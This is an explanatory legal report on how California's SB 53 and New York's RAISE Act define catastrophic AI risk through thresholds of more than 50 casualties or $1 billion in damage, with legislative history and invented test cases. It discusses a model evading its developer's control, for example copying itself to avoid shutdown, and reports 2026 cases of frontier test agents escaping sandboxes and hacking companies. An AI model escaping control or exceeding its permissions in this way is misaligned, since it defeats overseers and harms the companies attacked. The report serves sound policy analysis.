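# Whether fifty deaths or a billion dollars amounts to an AI catastrophe

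## What the laws mean by fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California and New York were the first two American states to pass safety laws for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

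Both laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which they define roughly as the risk that a single incident involving an advanced AI model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. These numbers are severity thresholds, the casualty counts or dollar amounts at which a law treats a harm as catastrophic.

Some industry critics say the threshold covers harms no worse than ordinary accidents, while safety advocates say it excludes grave events.

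### The definition, part by part

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is one long sentence. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, copies it almost word for word. A scenario has to satisfy every part of the definition, except that it needs to meet only one of the two thresholds, casualties or dollars.

The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", so it can apply before anyone has come to harm. In ordinary usage, those two adjectives mean that a developer need not plan for a danger that nobody could have anticipated or one too slight to matter. The severity threshold sets how bad an outcome has to be, but neither legislature specified how probable it has to be for the risk to count as foreseeable or material. The developer is usually the first to make that judgement, and two developers with the same test results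 could reasonably disagree.

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must also "materially contribute" to the deaths or the damage. Storage matters because thieves could copy a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) from a company that had never released the model. A material contribution need not be the only cause, or even the main one. If a terrorist does most of the work and a model supplies an essential part, the model has still contributed.

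New York's first version was stricter on this point. When a human inflicted the harm, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that both laws now use the broader standard.

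The casualty threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", which is most naturally read as one total for the dead and the seriously injured. Neither law defines a serious injury. This matters because the injured far outnumber the dead in most disasters, and the total can depend on whether a broken wrist counts as serious or only a life-threatening wound does.

The money test requires "more than one billion dollars" in damage to or loss of property. The property can be tangible or intangible, so it would ordinarily include software and patents as well as buildings. Both legislatures excluded any fall in the value of equity, so if a company's shares lose $5 billion in value after an AI-run cyberattack, that loss doesn't count toward the total. It is much less clear whether a firm's lost sales count as a loss of property, and for a big computer outage that question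 may decide whether the test is met. Neither definition adjusts the billion for inflation, so the threshold will fall in real terms as prices rise.

The casualties or losses must all come from a single incident, but neither law defines "incident". Suppose a model acting on its own drains $2 million from each of 600 companies over a month. The losses, $1.2 billion in total, would exceed the threshold if a court treated the thefts as one incident, but not if it treated each theft as a separate one.

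Finally, however many people die, an incident counts only if it involves one of three kinds of event that the law names: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The law also has a few exclusions, such as for information that the public can readily find elsewhere.

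### Why "fifty deaths" is the wrong shorthand

The laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, and the combined total must be at least 51, so the common shorthand "fifty deaths or a billion dollars" is wrong on both points. One death and 50 serious injuries would be enough. If 50 people died and nobody else was hurt, the event would qualify only if property loss passed a billion dollars. The two measures can't be added together, so an attack that kills 40 people, injures nobody else and destroys $900 million of property is below the threshold.

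Even careful readers often make this slip. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the full definition in its analysis of SB 53, but the synopsis shortens it to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". Gluck's chart gives "50+" people and "at least $1 billion", both of which change the threshold slightly. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, set a threshold of property damage "above $500 million", but the bill's threshold was at least $500 million.

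Most of these differences are tiny and would rarely change a result, but leaving out the injured makes the threshold look considerably higher than it is. Anyone who tests the figure on past disasters by counting only the dead will get the wrong answer for many of them. The largest error is in the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, which gives the casualty figure in the first version of New York's act as 100 million people instead of 100. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) is a safer guide to the current wording because it reproduces the statutory figures exactly.

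### Who has to care

Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This revenue threshold is easy to confuse with the damage figure in SB 1047, which measures harm.

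The two laws differ slightly in reach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, and exempts universities doing academic research. California's law has neither limit. The California Legislature also repeated the definition of catastrophic risk in a separate chapter that protects whistleblowers, where it refers to any "foundation model", a wider class of general-purpose models with no minimum computing power. That chapter can therefore protect an employee of a frontier developer who warns of a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models.

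The laws mostly require documentation and reporting. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and must summarise its assessments when it releases a new model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish basic facts about each new model and report certain safety incidents to the state.

### Four versions of the figure

The current numbers had two predecessors, and people often mix them up. One was SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The other was the original text of New York's RAISE Act. New York has two texts because the governor signs the original bill in return for a separate bill containing the agreed changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed that separate bill, S. 8828, on March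 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

The table gives the figures as they appear in the legal texts. Those for SB 1047 come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
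| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage, with yearly inflation adjustment from 2026 | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
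| Single incident? | No general requirement; a series of cyberattacks could count | No such requirement | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Hochul signed it in December 2025; S. 8828 replaced it | In effect since January 1, 2026 | In effect from January 1, 2027 |

The two older texts use the term "critical harm" where the later ones use "catastrophic risk". Critical harm is the harm itself, and the duties in those texts refer to an unreasonable risk of it. SB 1047's dollar threshold did not apply to weapons. A chemical or biological attack had to cause mass casualties, a phrase the bill did not define. SB 1047 also had a catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity", which none of the later texts has.

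The later version of New York's law widened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 51, but also narrowed it by adding a single-incident rule. For a slow-moving fraud or a string of smaller attacks, that rule probably matters more than the lower threshold.

### Too high or too low for what?

A town might sensibly require an evacuation plan from every hall that holds more than 50 people, but it would be absurd to close them all. Whether 50 is too low a threshold depends on what the town does with halls that exceed it.

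A severity threshold works in the same way. It may trigger a planning duty (to assess a risk in advance and write down how to manage it), a disclosure duty (to publish plans, assessments or test results) or a reporting duty (to tell the authorities about an incident that has happened or is imminent). Meeting these duties at a low threshold takes a developer some staff time and candour. The consequences are much more serious when the threshold is a liability trigger, above which someone can sue the developer or penalise it for the harm, or when it gives officials blocking power, the legal power to halt a model's development, release or internal use. An industry critic can consistently accept 50 casualties as the threshold for requiring a plan but reject it as the threshold for letting the state stop a release.

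A liability shield, which protects a developer from claims if it has met stated conditions, would reverse the two camps' positions. Suppose a legislature gave any developer that had published a safety plan immunity for all harms above a certain size. Lowering the figure would then extend the protection to more disasters, so developers would want it low and safety advocates would want it high.

New York's RAISE Act became gentler on developers overall when it was amended, even though its casualty figure fell from 100 to 51, so that figure alone is a misleading guide to how strict the law is. The first version barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act has no such ban. Its penalties stop at $1 million and $3 million,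 and they apply when a developer fails to publish, to report, to tell the truth or to follow its own plan.

Judging the threshold therefore takes more than looking at the number itself. The history of the bills may show whether legislators had reasons for choosing 50 deaths and a billion dollars. The listed pathways determine which disasters can count, and the duties determine what follows when one does. One can then test the figures against technological disasters, the worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024, and past chemical, biological and radiological attacks. The two complaints can be weighed fairly only after that. Another question is whether a low figure helps prevent much larger disasters, as it might if smaller events are precursors that share the larger ones' causes. The last check is to work out what would change if the figures were different.

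## How legislators arrived at the figures

Between June 2024 and September 2025, the casualty figure in California's AI safety bills went from no number to 100 and then to 50, and the dollar figure rose from $500 million to $1 billion. Committee papers show that the cut from 100 to 50 happened within an eight-week period. When the committees explained the definition, they gave no calculation for any of the figures and no reason for the cut. The numbers most likely came from drafting and bargaining.

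### SB 1047 put a number on money but not on deaths

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published its analysis of the first one, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill's thresholds were then "mass casualties", with no number, and $500 million of damage, and they were the same when Newsom vetoed the bill three months later.

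The committee rewrote much of the bill that month, removing an exemption, putting the planned regulator under a five-member board and requiring outside audits from 2028. Its summary of the amendments lists no change to the harm figures, and they were the same when the Legislature passed the bill later that summer. The wording around them changed only slightly. In June, cyberattack damage could be added up over "multiple related incidents", which became a series of cyberattacks in the final text.

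Leaving "mass casualties" undefined would have been awkward for developers. A judge ruling after an attack could decide whether, say, 30 deaths were enough, using the $500 million figure as a rough guide to how serious the Legislature meant the harm to be. But the bill required developers to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm before using or releasing it, so they would have had to make that judgement in advance, and two careful companies could have planned for disasters of very different sizes.

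The committee didn't explain the $500 million either. It opened its analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of possible human extinction, and it said the bill's ban on using or releasing a model was for "extreme cases". It did not say why those cases should begin at $500 million in damage, which is far less severe than extinction.

In his veto message, which the same committee reprinted at length in September 2025, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was working in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. In the reprinted passages, he did not dispute the $500 million figure or ask for the bill to specify a number of deaths.

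After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group and published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener then rewrote SB 53 based on the report's recommendations.

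### SB 53's casualty figure fell from 100 to 50

The rebuilt bill set its thresholds at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing. The damage threshold was twice SB 1047's, and the committee did not comment on the increase.

The dates in the following table come from the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the figures come from the committees' analyses.

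| Date in 2025 | Step | Casualty figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Wiener amends the bill | More than 100 |
| July 16 | The privacy committee approves it, subject to amendments | More than 100 in the text under review |
| July 17 | The Assembly makes amendments | No figure in the analysis of this text |
| August 29 | The appropriations committee approves it, subject to further amendments | No figure in the committee's results |
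| September 2 | The Assembly makes amendments | More than 50 |
| September 5 | The Assembly amends the bill again | More than 50 |
| September 29 | Newsom signs it | More than 50 |

The figure of 50 first appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 text prepared for Assembly members before their floor vote. It repeats a paragraph from the July analysis almost word for word but changes "more than 100 deaths" to "more than 50 deaths". Either the July 17 or the September 2 amendments must therefore have lowered the figure, but the committee papers don't show which.

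Neither committee mentioned the halving of the casualty figure when it summarised its amendments. The privacy committee listed seven changes in July, including a revenue threshold of $100 million for developers, annual audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) lists two changes to SB 53, removing the audits and raising the revenue threshold to $500 million. Both summaries read like complete lists, but at least one is incomplete.

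The appropriations committee's wording slightly favours July. For several other bills, the committee listed particular amendments "among other changes", but it did not use those words for SB 53. This is weak evidence because the SB 53 entry is a single sentence in a 44-page list. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations had also analysed the July 17 text in August, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but gave no casualty figure.

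### What the negotiators said

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held a second hearing on the bill on September 11 because the Assembly had amended it so heavily since July. For that hearing, the committee listed 13 ways the bill had changed, but it didn't include the lower casualty figure. It may have left that change out because the list was meant to show how the bill "has since been narrowed" to meet its opponents' concerns, and halving the casualty figure widened the bill.

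Wiener also went through the amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He covered the computing and revenue thresholds, the penalty of $1 million per violation, and the decision to let companies report confidentially on models they use only internally. He did not mention the casualty figure, and no committee member asked about it.

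Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, came closest to describing the bargaining. He told the committee that the final round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. That round was on September 5, but the figure of 50 was already in the bill on September 2, so his statement doesn't show that those negotiations produced it. Wiener said, less specifically, that he had worked with stakeholders, including the administration, after the July hearing and had then taken "a series of amendments on the floor". Those amendments could include the September 2 text, so the talks may have produced the figure, but neither man said that they did.

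The sponsors may also have accepted a narrower definition in return for a lower number. The definition did become narrower over the same summer. The July text counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted law counts only harm from a single incident. Under the July text, the month of thefts from 600 companies in the earlier example would have been a course of conduct, and the total would have met the money threshold with little argument.

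The July text also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, whereas the enacted law requires the model to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. The money threshold changed too. It first applied to damage to "rights in money or property" and now applies to damage to or loss of property, with falls in the value of equity excluded. (The September analysis has the new phrase in its summary of the bill and the old one in its commentary, which suggests how quickly the text was moving.)

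The timing makes a trade hard to establish. In August the appropriations committee still used "dangerous capabilities" as a separate term. The drafters folded it into the definition of catastrophic risk only later, so at least part of the narrowing came after July 17. If the figure of 50 was added on July 17, it came before those concessions and was probably not given in exchange for them. A trade is possible if it was added on September 2.

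As in New York, the lower casualty figure came with narrower wording. A mass poisoning that kills 70 people now meets the threshold, but the law has become harder to trigger with a cyberattack that criminals direct themselves with a model's help.

### New York's figures are not independent evidence

New York's Legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. A month later Wiener's text had almost the same thresholds, 100 casualties and $1 billion, and the same unusual phrase about damage to "rights in money or property". The match is so close that one drafter probably worked from the other's text, or both from a common source.

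The later match, at 50, came about because New York copied California's definition in March 2026 to align the two laws. This was a good reason to adopt the figure, since a company operating in both states can then assess one kind of risk instead of two slightly different ones. But it would have been an equally good reason to adopt 100 if California had stayed at that number.

The figure of 50 that two large states have settled on should be counted as one decision, as should the earlier figure of 100. If the two legislatures had studied the question separately and reached the same number, that would be some evidence that the number was sensible, but there is no sign that this happened.

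### A negotiated figure, as far as anyone can tell

A legislature could calculate a threshold from inputs such as the number of seriously injured people a large city's hospitals can treat in a day before they need outside help. Critics could then dispute the hospital data, and a better estimate would lead to a different threshold. A negotiated threshold may also be sensible, but it is whatever figure enough of the people involved will accept, so there are no inputs to check.

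The figures suggest that the thresholds were negotiated. The Legislature lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 but left the property damage threshold at $1 billion, which raised the implied rate from about $10 million to about $20 million per casualty. A drafter who had set the two thresholds to be equally grave, and who held that rate constant, would have cut the damage threshold to $500 million. The two figures therefore probably didn't come from a single calculation, though each could still have been calculated separately.

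The privacy committee came closest to justifying the figures in its September analysis. It quoted the Working Group's advice to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee then wrote that the bill defines catastrophic risk "to that end" and gave the full definition, including the 50 people and the billion dollars.

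The committee's argument supports only part of that definition. It reasoned that making a weapon or launching a large cyberattack used to take expert knowledge, which a frontier model can now supply. For instance, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a model could guide that person through making one. This is a reason to list weapons and cyberattacks in the law, but it does not help decide whether the threshold should be 50 people or 5,000, because a model can add to the risk of a small attack as well as a large one.

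The other evidence that Wiener and his allies drew from the Working Group also doesn't show how many casualties should make a disaster catastrophic. A California Senate press release from Wiener's office quoted the group's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since its draft report of March 2025, but that finding bears on how likely a disaster is.

The Working Group's advice on thresholds, in the passages the committee quoted, concerns which models and developers a law should cover. The group warned against relying on a single measure and discussed computing power, cost, number of users and capability tests. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to change the measures as the technology developed. The July version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" and would have required the attorney general to consider, among other things,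 whether a company could tell in advance that the law would apply to it and whether outsiders could check. Nobody wrote a comparable list for the severity threshold.

The figure also did not come up when Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener at the September hearing for the worst scenario he had in mind. He described models that help to create weapons of mass destruction, attacks that shut down the banking system or the electric grid, and cybercrimes that affect huge numbers of people. He also mentioned models that had encouraged children to kill themselves, and said that such a case "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". He was speaking off the cuff, but one death cannot meet a threshold of more than 50 casualties. He seems to have been thinking about types of harm rather than the number.

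Legislators set the figures without a calculation, although there were people who could have done one. The appropriations committee's analysis includes estimates that the bill would cost the state's Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff positions. Budget rules give staff a reason to produce such estimates, but no equivalent rule makes a legislature explain how it decided how many casualties amount to a catastrophe.

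The figure of 50 has no expert analysis behind it for defenders to cite or critics to find errors in, so both have to argue from its practical effects. The lack of analysis doesn't make 50 a bad choice.

The figures of 50 casualties and a billion dollars are likely to last, because no agency has the job of reviewing them and changing either would take a new bill. The enacted law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Legislature left "catastrophic risk", the definition that contains both figures, off that list.

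## Checking which kinds of event can count

A disaster could kill thousands of people and still not count as catastrophic under SB 53, because the severity threshold applies only to harm from one of the three kinds of event that the definition lists.

### The three pathways

AGORA's online collection of AI laws includes the full act as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act's weapons pathway covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applies when a model gives "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing one, even if a human does everything else. Because release counts as well as creation, helping a thief spread a stolen nerve agent would qualify.

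Neither California nor New York defined "expert-level". Gluck calls it a relatively high standard, but how high depends on the kind of expert, because a chemistry teacher and a weapons scientist would give very different help.

The pathway for autonomous conduct covers what a model does "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes obtaining property by false pretences. It is unclear how much supervision counts as meaningful, for example whether glancing at a dashboard twice a day would be enough.

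The short list of crimes leaves out manslaughter and arson, so if a model deliberately burned down a $2 billion factory with machinery it had permission to run, and hurt nobody, the fire would not count under this pathway. A machine's state of mind is also a problem, because murder differs from manslaughter largely in what the killer intended or knew. A court would have to imagine a human doing what the model did, but the statute gives no guidance on what to assume that human intended or knew.

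The control pathway covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It doesn't require a crime, and evading either the developer or the user appears to be enough. A clear example would be a model that copied itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown. A malfunction is a much weaker example, since "evading" suggests more than a mistake.

Suppose a criminal tricks a model into ignoring its developer's safety rules and then directs it through a cyberattack. The autonomous pathway doesn't apply, because a human is in charge. The control pathway might apply, if a model can evade its developer's control while still obeying its user. That reading would bring back many of the human-directed attacks that the Legislature removed from the bill in 2025, so a court would probably hesitate to adopt it.

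### What the earlier lists covered

SB 1047 and the first version of New York's act used different lists.

| | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Creation or use of such a weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Only on critical infrastructure; the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it | No separate entry, but an attack could count as a crime | On any target; the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
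| Other crimes | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with no meaningful human intervention | Only murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Evading control | No separate entry | No separate entry | Yes |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | No | No |

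SB 1047 was wider in most respects. It covered crimes of gross negligence, and it covered a model that gave human hackers precise instructions. But it was narrower on cyberattacks, because the target had to be critical infrastructure, which the California Legislature defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. An attack on an ordinary software company would probably not have qualified.

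The clause on other grave harms was already in an earlier version of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version ends its list with "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security". The clause could cover harms that nobody had thought to list, whereas SB 53 covers them only if they fit one of the three pathways.

### The exclusions

An event that fits a pathway can still drop out, because SB 53 excludes three sources of risk.

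One exclusion in SB 53 covers information that a model supplies when the public can get it "in a substantially similar form" from another source. That source can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but the information had to be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". SB 53 leaves those words out, which gives developers a better argument that information in a specialist journal in a university library counts as public.

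The exclusion covers information but not other kinds of help. Forty scientific papers may together contain everything an attacker needs, but a model that extracts the relevant steps, puts them in order and corrects the attacker's mistakes has produced something that arguably doesn't exist in similar form anywhere else. This matters in practice because such help is often what makes a model dangerous when a novice uses it.

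SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which SB 1047 did not mention. A lawful U.S. military operation that used a frontier model would not count, however many people it killed. The exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This mostly repeats a requirement in the main definition. The exclusion would protect a model's developer if, for example, a company used the model to draft emails and the company's separate control software caused a refinery explosion.

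### A test in five steps

Put in order, the parts of the definition make a test that anyone can apply to an event:

1. Covered model: a frontier model was involved. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 fails here, because its cause was a faulty update to conventional software.
2. Listed pathway: the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or one of the four crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
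3. Material contribution: the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model contributed materially to the harm.
4. Exclusions: none of the three applies.
5. Severity threshold: a single incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or caused more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

An event that fails any step doesn't count, so the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. Checking the figure last saves work, because nobody has to decide which of 70 injuries were serious if the event isn't of a listed kind.

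These steps are for judging an event that has already happened. A developer planning ahead has to imagine the event first, and also decide whether its risk is foreseeable and material.

### Four invented cases

The table applies the test to four made-up events. "Pass" under exclusions means that no exclusion applies.

| Event | Covered model | Pathway | Material contribution | Exclusions | Threshold | Result |
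|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic release, 60 seriously injured | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass | Doubtful | Pass | Probably counts |
| Crash of AI-driven vehicles, 55 dead | Doubtful | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Does not count |
| Trading error, $3 billion lost | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Does not count |
| Break-ins at three companies, little damage | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Does not count |

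In the toxic release, a man with no training in chemistry spends several weeks planning an attack on a crowded station with a frontier model's help. He releases a gas that factories use legally. It seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody.

The gas is an industrial product, but someone who releases it to hurt people is using it as a weapon in the ordinary sense. Whether the event counts therefore depends on the help the attacker got from the model. It counts if the model's output identified and fixed flaws in the plan, but not if it only repeated the warnings on a published safety sheet, since that help is not expert-level and the exclusion for public information would also apply. Most attackers would probably get a mixture of the two, and neither legislature explained how to treat a plan that is nine-tenths public. Investigators would need the record of the attacker's conversations with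 the model to determine what help it provided.

In the crash, the model controlling a convoy of driverless buses misjudges a bend in heavy rain, and 55 passengers die. Nobody intends any harm. The model may well not count as a frontier model, because the definition covers only general-purpose models. Even if it does, the crash fails at the pathway step. It involves no weapon or cyberattack, a human driver who made the same mistake would not have committed murder or assault, and misjudging a bend does not look like evading control. The answer could be different if the model had found a way around a supervisor's order to stop the buses.

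The same crash would have fitted the crime pathway in both older texts, California's SB 1047 and New York's first version, if a human driver would have been grossly negligent to take the bend at that speed. It still would not have counted in New York, because the threshold was 100 deaths and the crash killed 55. New York's amended act has a low enough threshold but no longer has a pathway that fits the crash. In California, a judge would have had to decide whether 55 deaths were "mass casualties".

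In the trading case, a bank lets a model trade on its behalf within set limits. The model misreads a price feed and loses $3 billion in an afternoon. The loss was an honest mistake, not theft, and the model stayed within its limits, so it didn't evade anyone's control. If it had lied to other traders to get better prices, that could have been theft by false pretences, and if it had disabled the limits, the control pathway might apply.

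The loss may not meet the money threshold either, although it is three times the figure. The exclusion for lost equity value may cover the bank's losses on shares. It would not cover losses on bonds or currencies, but it is debatable whether a bad trade is a "loss of property" when the bank willingly paid the money. Even SB 1047's clause on other grave harms would probably not have covered this case, since it was limited to harms to public safety and security.

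The break-ins fit the list best. A developer is testing an agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, when the agent leaves its test environment without permission and breaks into three companies' systems. It has carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and has probably evaded control too. But repairs cost the companies only $200,000, so the event doesn't count, solely because the harm is too small.

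Something close to this case happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes it as one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded only that state reporting laws "arguably" did not apply. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and none of them triggered California's law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law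 it once fought*.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. SB 1047's list of critical harms would not have helped much, since Hugging Face is hard to describe as critical infrastructure. But the bill separately defined reportable safety incidents, which included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Nobody had to be hurt first, so the hack would probably have been reportable.

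A small break-in can also matter under SB 53, because catastrophic risk concerns what could happen. If an agent can get into three companies and do $200,000 of damage, its developer has to consider whether the agent could get into a bank and do far more.

### A closed list or an open one

In three of the invented cases, casualties or losses exceed one of the figures, but only the toxic release has a good chance of counting. Lowering the figures would not make the crash or the trading error count, so covering accidents like these would require changing the law's list of qualifying events.

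The best argument for a closed list is that developers know in advance what they have to plan for. California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a compliant plan, and it would be unfair to fine a company for omitting a harm that the Legislature had also missed. A closed list also keeps the law from duplicating the work of agencies that already regulate vehicles and financial markets.

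The argument for an open list is that nobody knows what future models will do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave society vulnerable. A fixed list carries the first risk. If a model gave hundreds of hospitals the same wrong advice about a drug and 200 patients died, the deaths would fit none of SB 53's pathways.

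The final clause in SB 1047's list of critical harms covered only harms comparable in severity to the others, and judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list narrowly, in light of the specific items before it. Still, a developer could never have been sure that it had tested for every harm that would count, and the bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

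An open clause is much easier to defend when the main duty is to plan, since a developer then only has to write a few extra pages on unexpected harms. California did the reverse, combining an open list with a ban in SB 1047 and a closed list with a planning duty in SB 53. A closed list with regular reviews would be a sensible compromise, and New York has taken a step towards one. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the office that administers it to send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report, from January 2028, with any recommended updates to the law. Those could include a new pathway or a different figure.

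### Quoting the figures without the list

Fortune (2026) described catastrophic risks under SB 53 as "incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage". This description omits the law's list of qualifying events, which makes the law seem to cover many more accidents than it does. A reader who applied it to the invented cases would wrongly include the bus crash, might include the trading error, and would leave out the toxic release because nobody died.

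A short summary can still include the list of events that count. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the figures, counts serious injuries, and adds that the incident must relate to "CBRN uplift, autonomous crime, or loss of control". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and uplift is help that makes an attack easier.) That wording is still slightly too broad, because "autonomous crime" would include arson, which is not one of the four crimes listed in the law. Gluck's chart is also too broad, since it refers only to "a crime".

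## Checking what duty the figure triggers

The table shows what a lower severity threshold would do under each kind of legal rule. SB 3444, in the last row, is a 2026 Illinois bill.

| Rule | Where | What the figure decides | Effect of a lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and disclosure duties | SB 53, amended RAISE Act | Which risks a developer's plan has to cover | Slightly longer plans |
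| Reporting duty | SB 53, amended RAISE Act | Very little, because other triggers start at one injury | Few extra reports |
| Duty of reasonable care | SB 1047 | Which harms a developer must take care to prevent | More conduct that the state can take to court |
| Liability shield | Illinois SB 3444 | Which harms a developer need not pay for | More victims without a claim |

### Planning and disclosure

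SB 53 calls a large developer's safety plan a frontier AI framework, and the text on AGORA lists ten topics it must cover. They include how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The plan must also cover models the company uses only internally. The company must review the plan at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

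The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is worded slightly more strictly than California's law. A developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while one in California must describe how it "approaches" them. Both states require a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company in California can set a different reasonable schedule on its own, but one in New York needs the state's agreement.

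Neither legislature set a minimum level of safety. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards but can face a penalty for breaking its plan, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

A lower casualty figure would probably add little to this work. A tester can find out whether a model helps a novice correct a failed step in making a nerve agent, but can't tell from the result whether an attack would kill 30 people or 300, because that depends on the weather, the crowd and luck. A developer that has planned for an attack with 51 casualties has already done nearly all the planning needed for one with 20.

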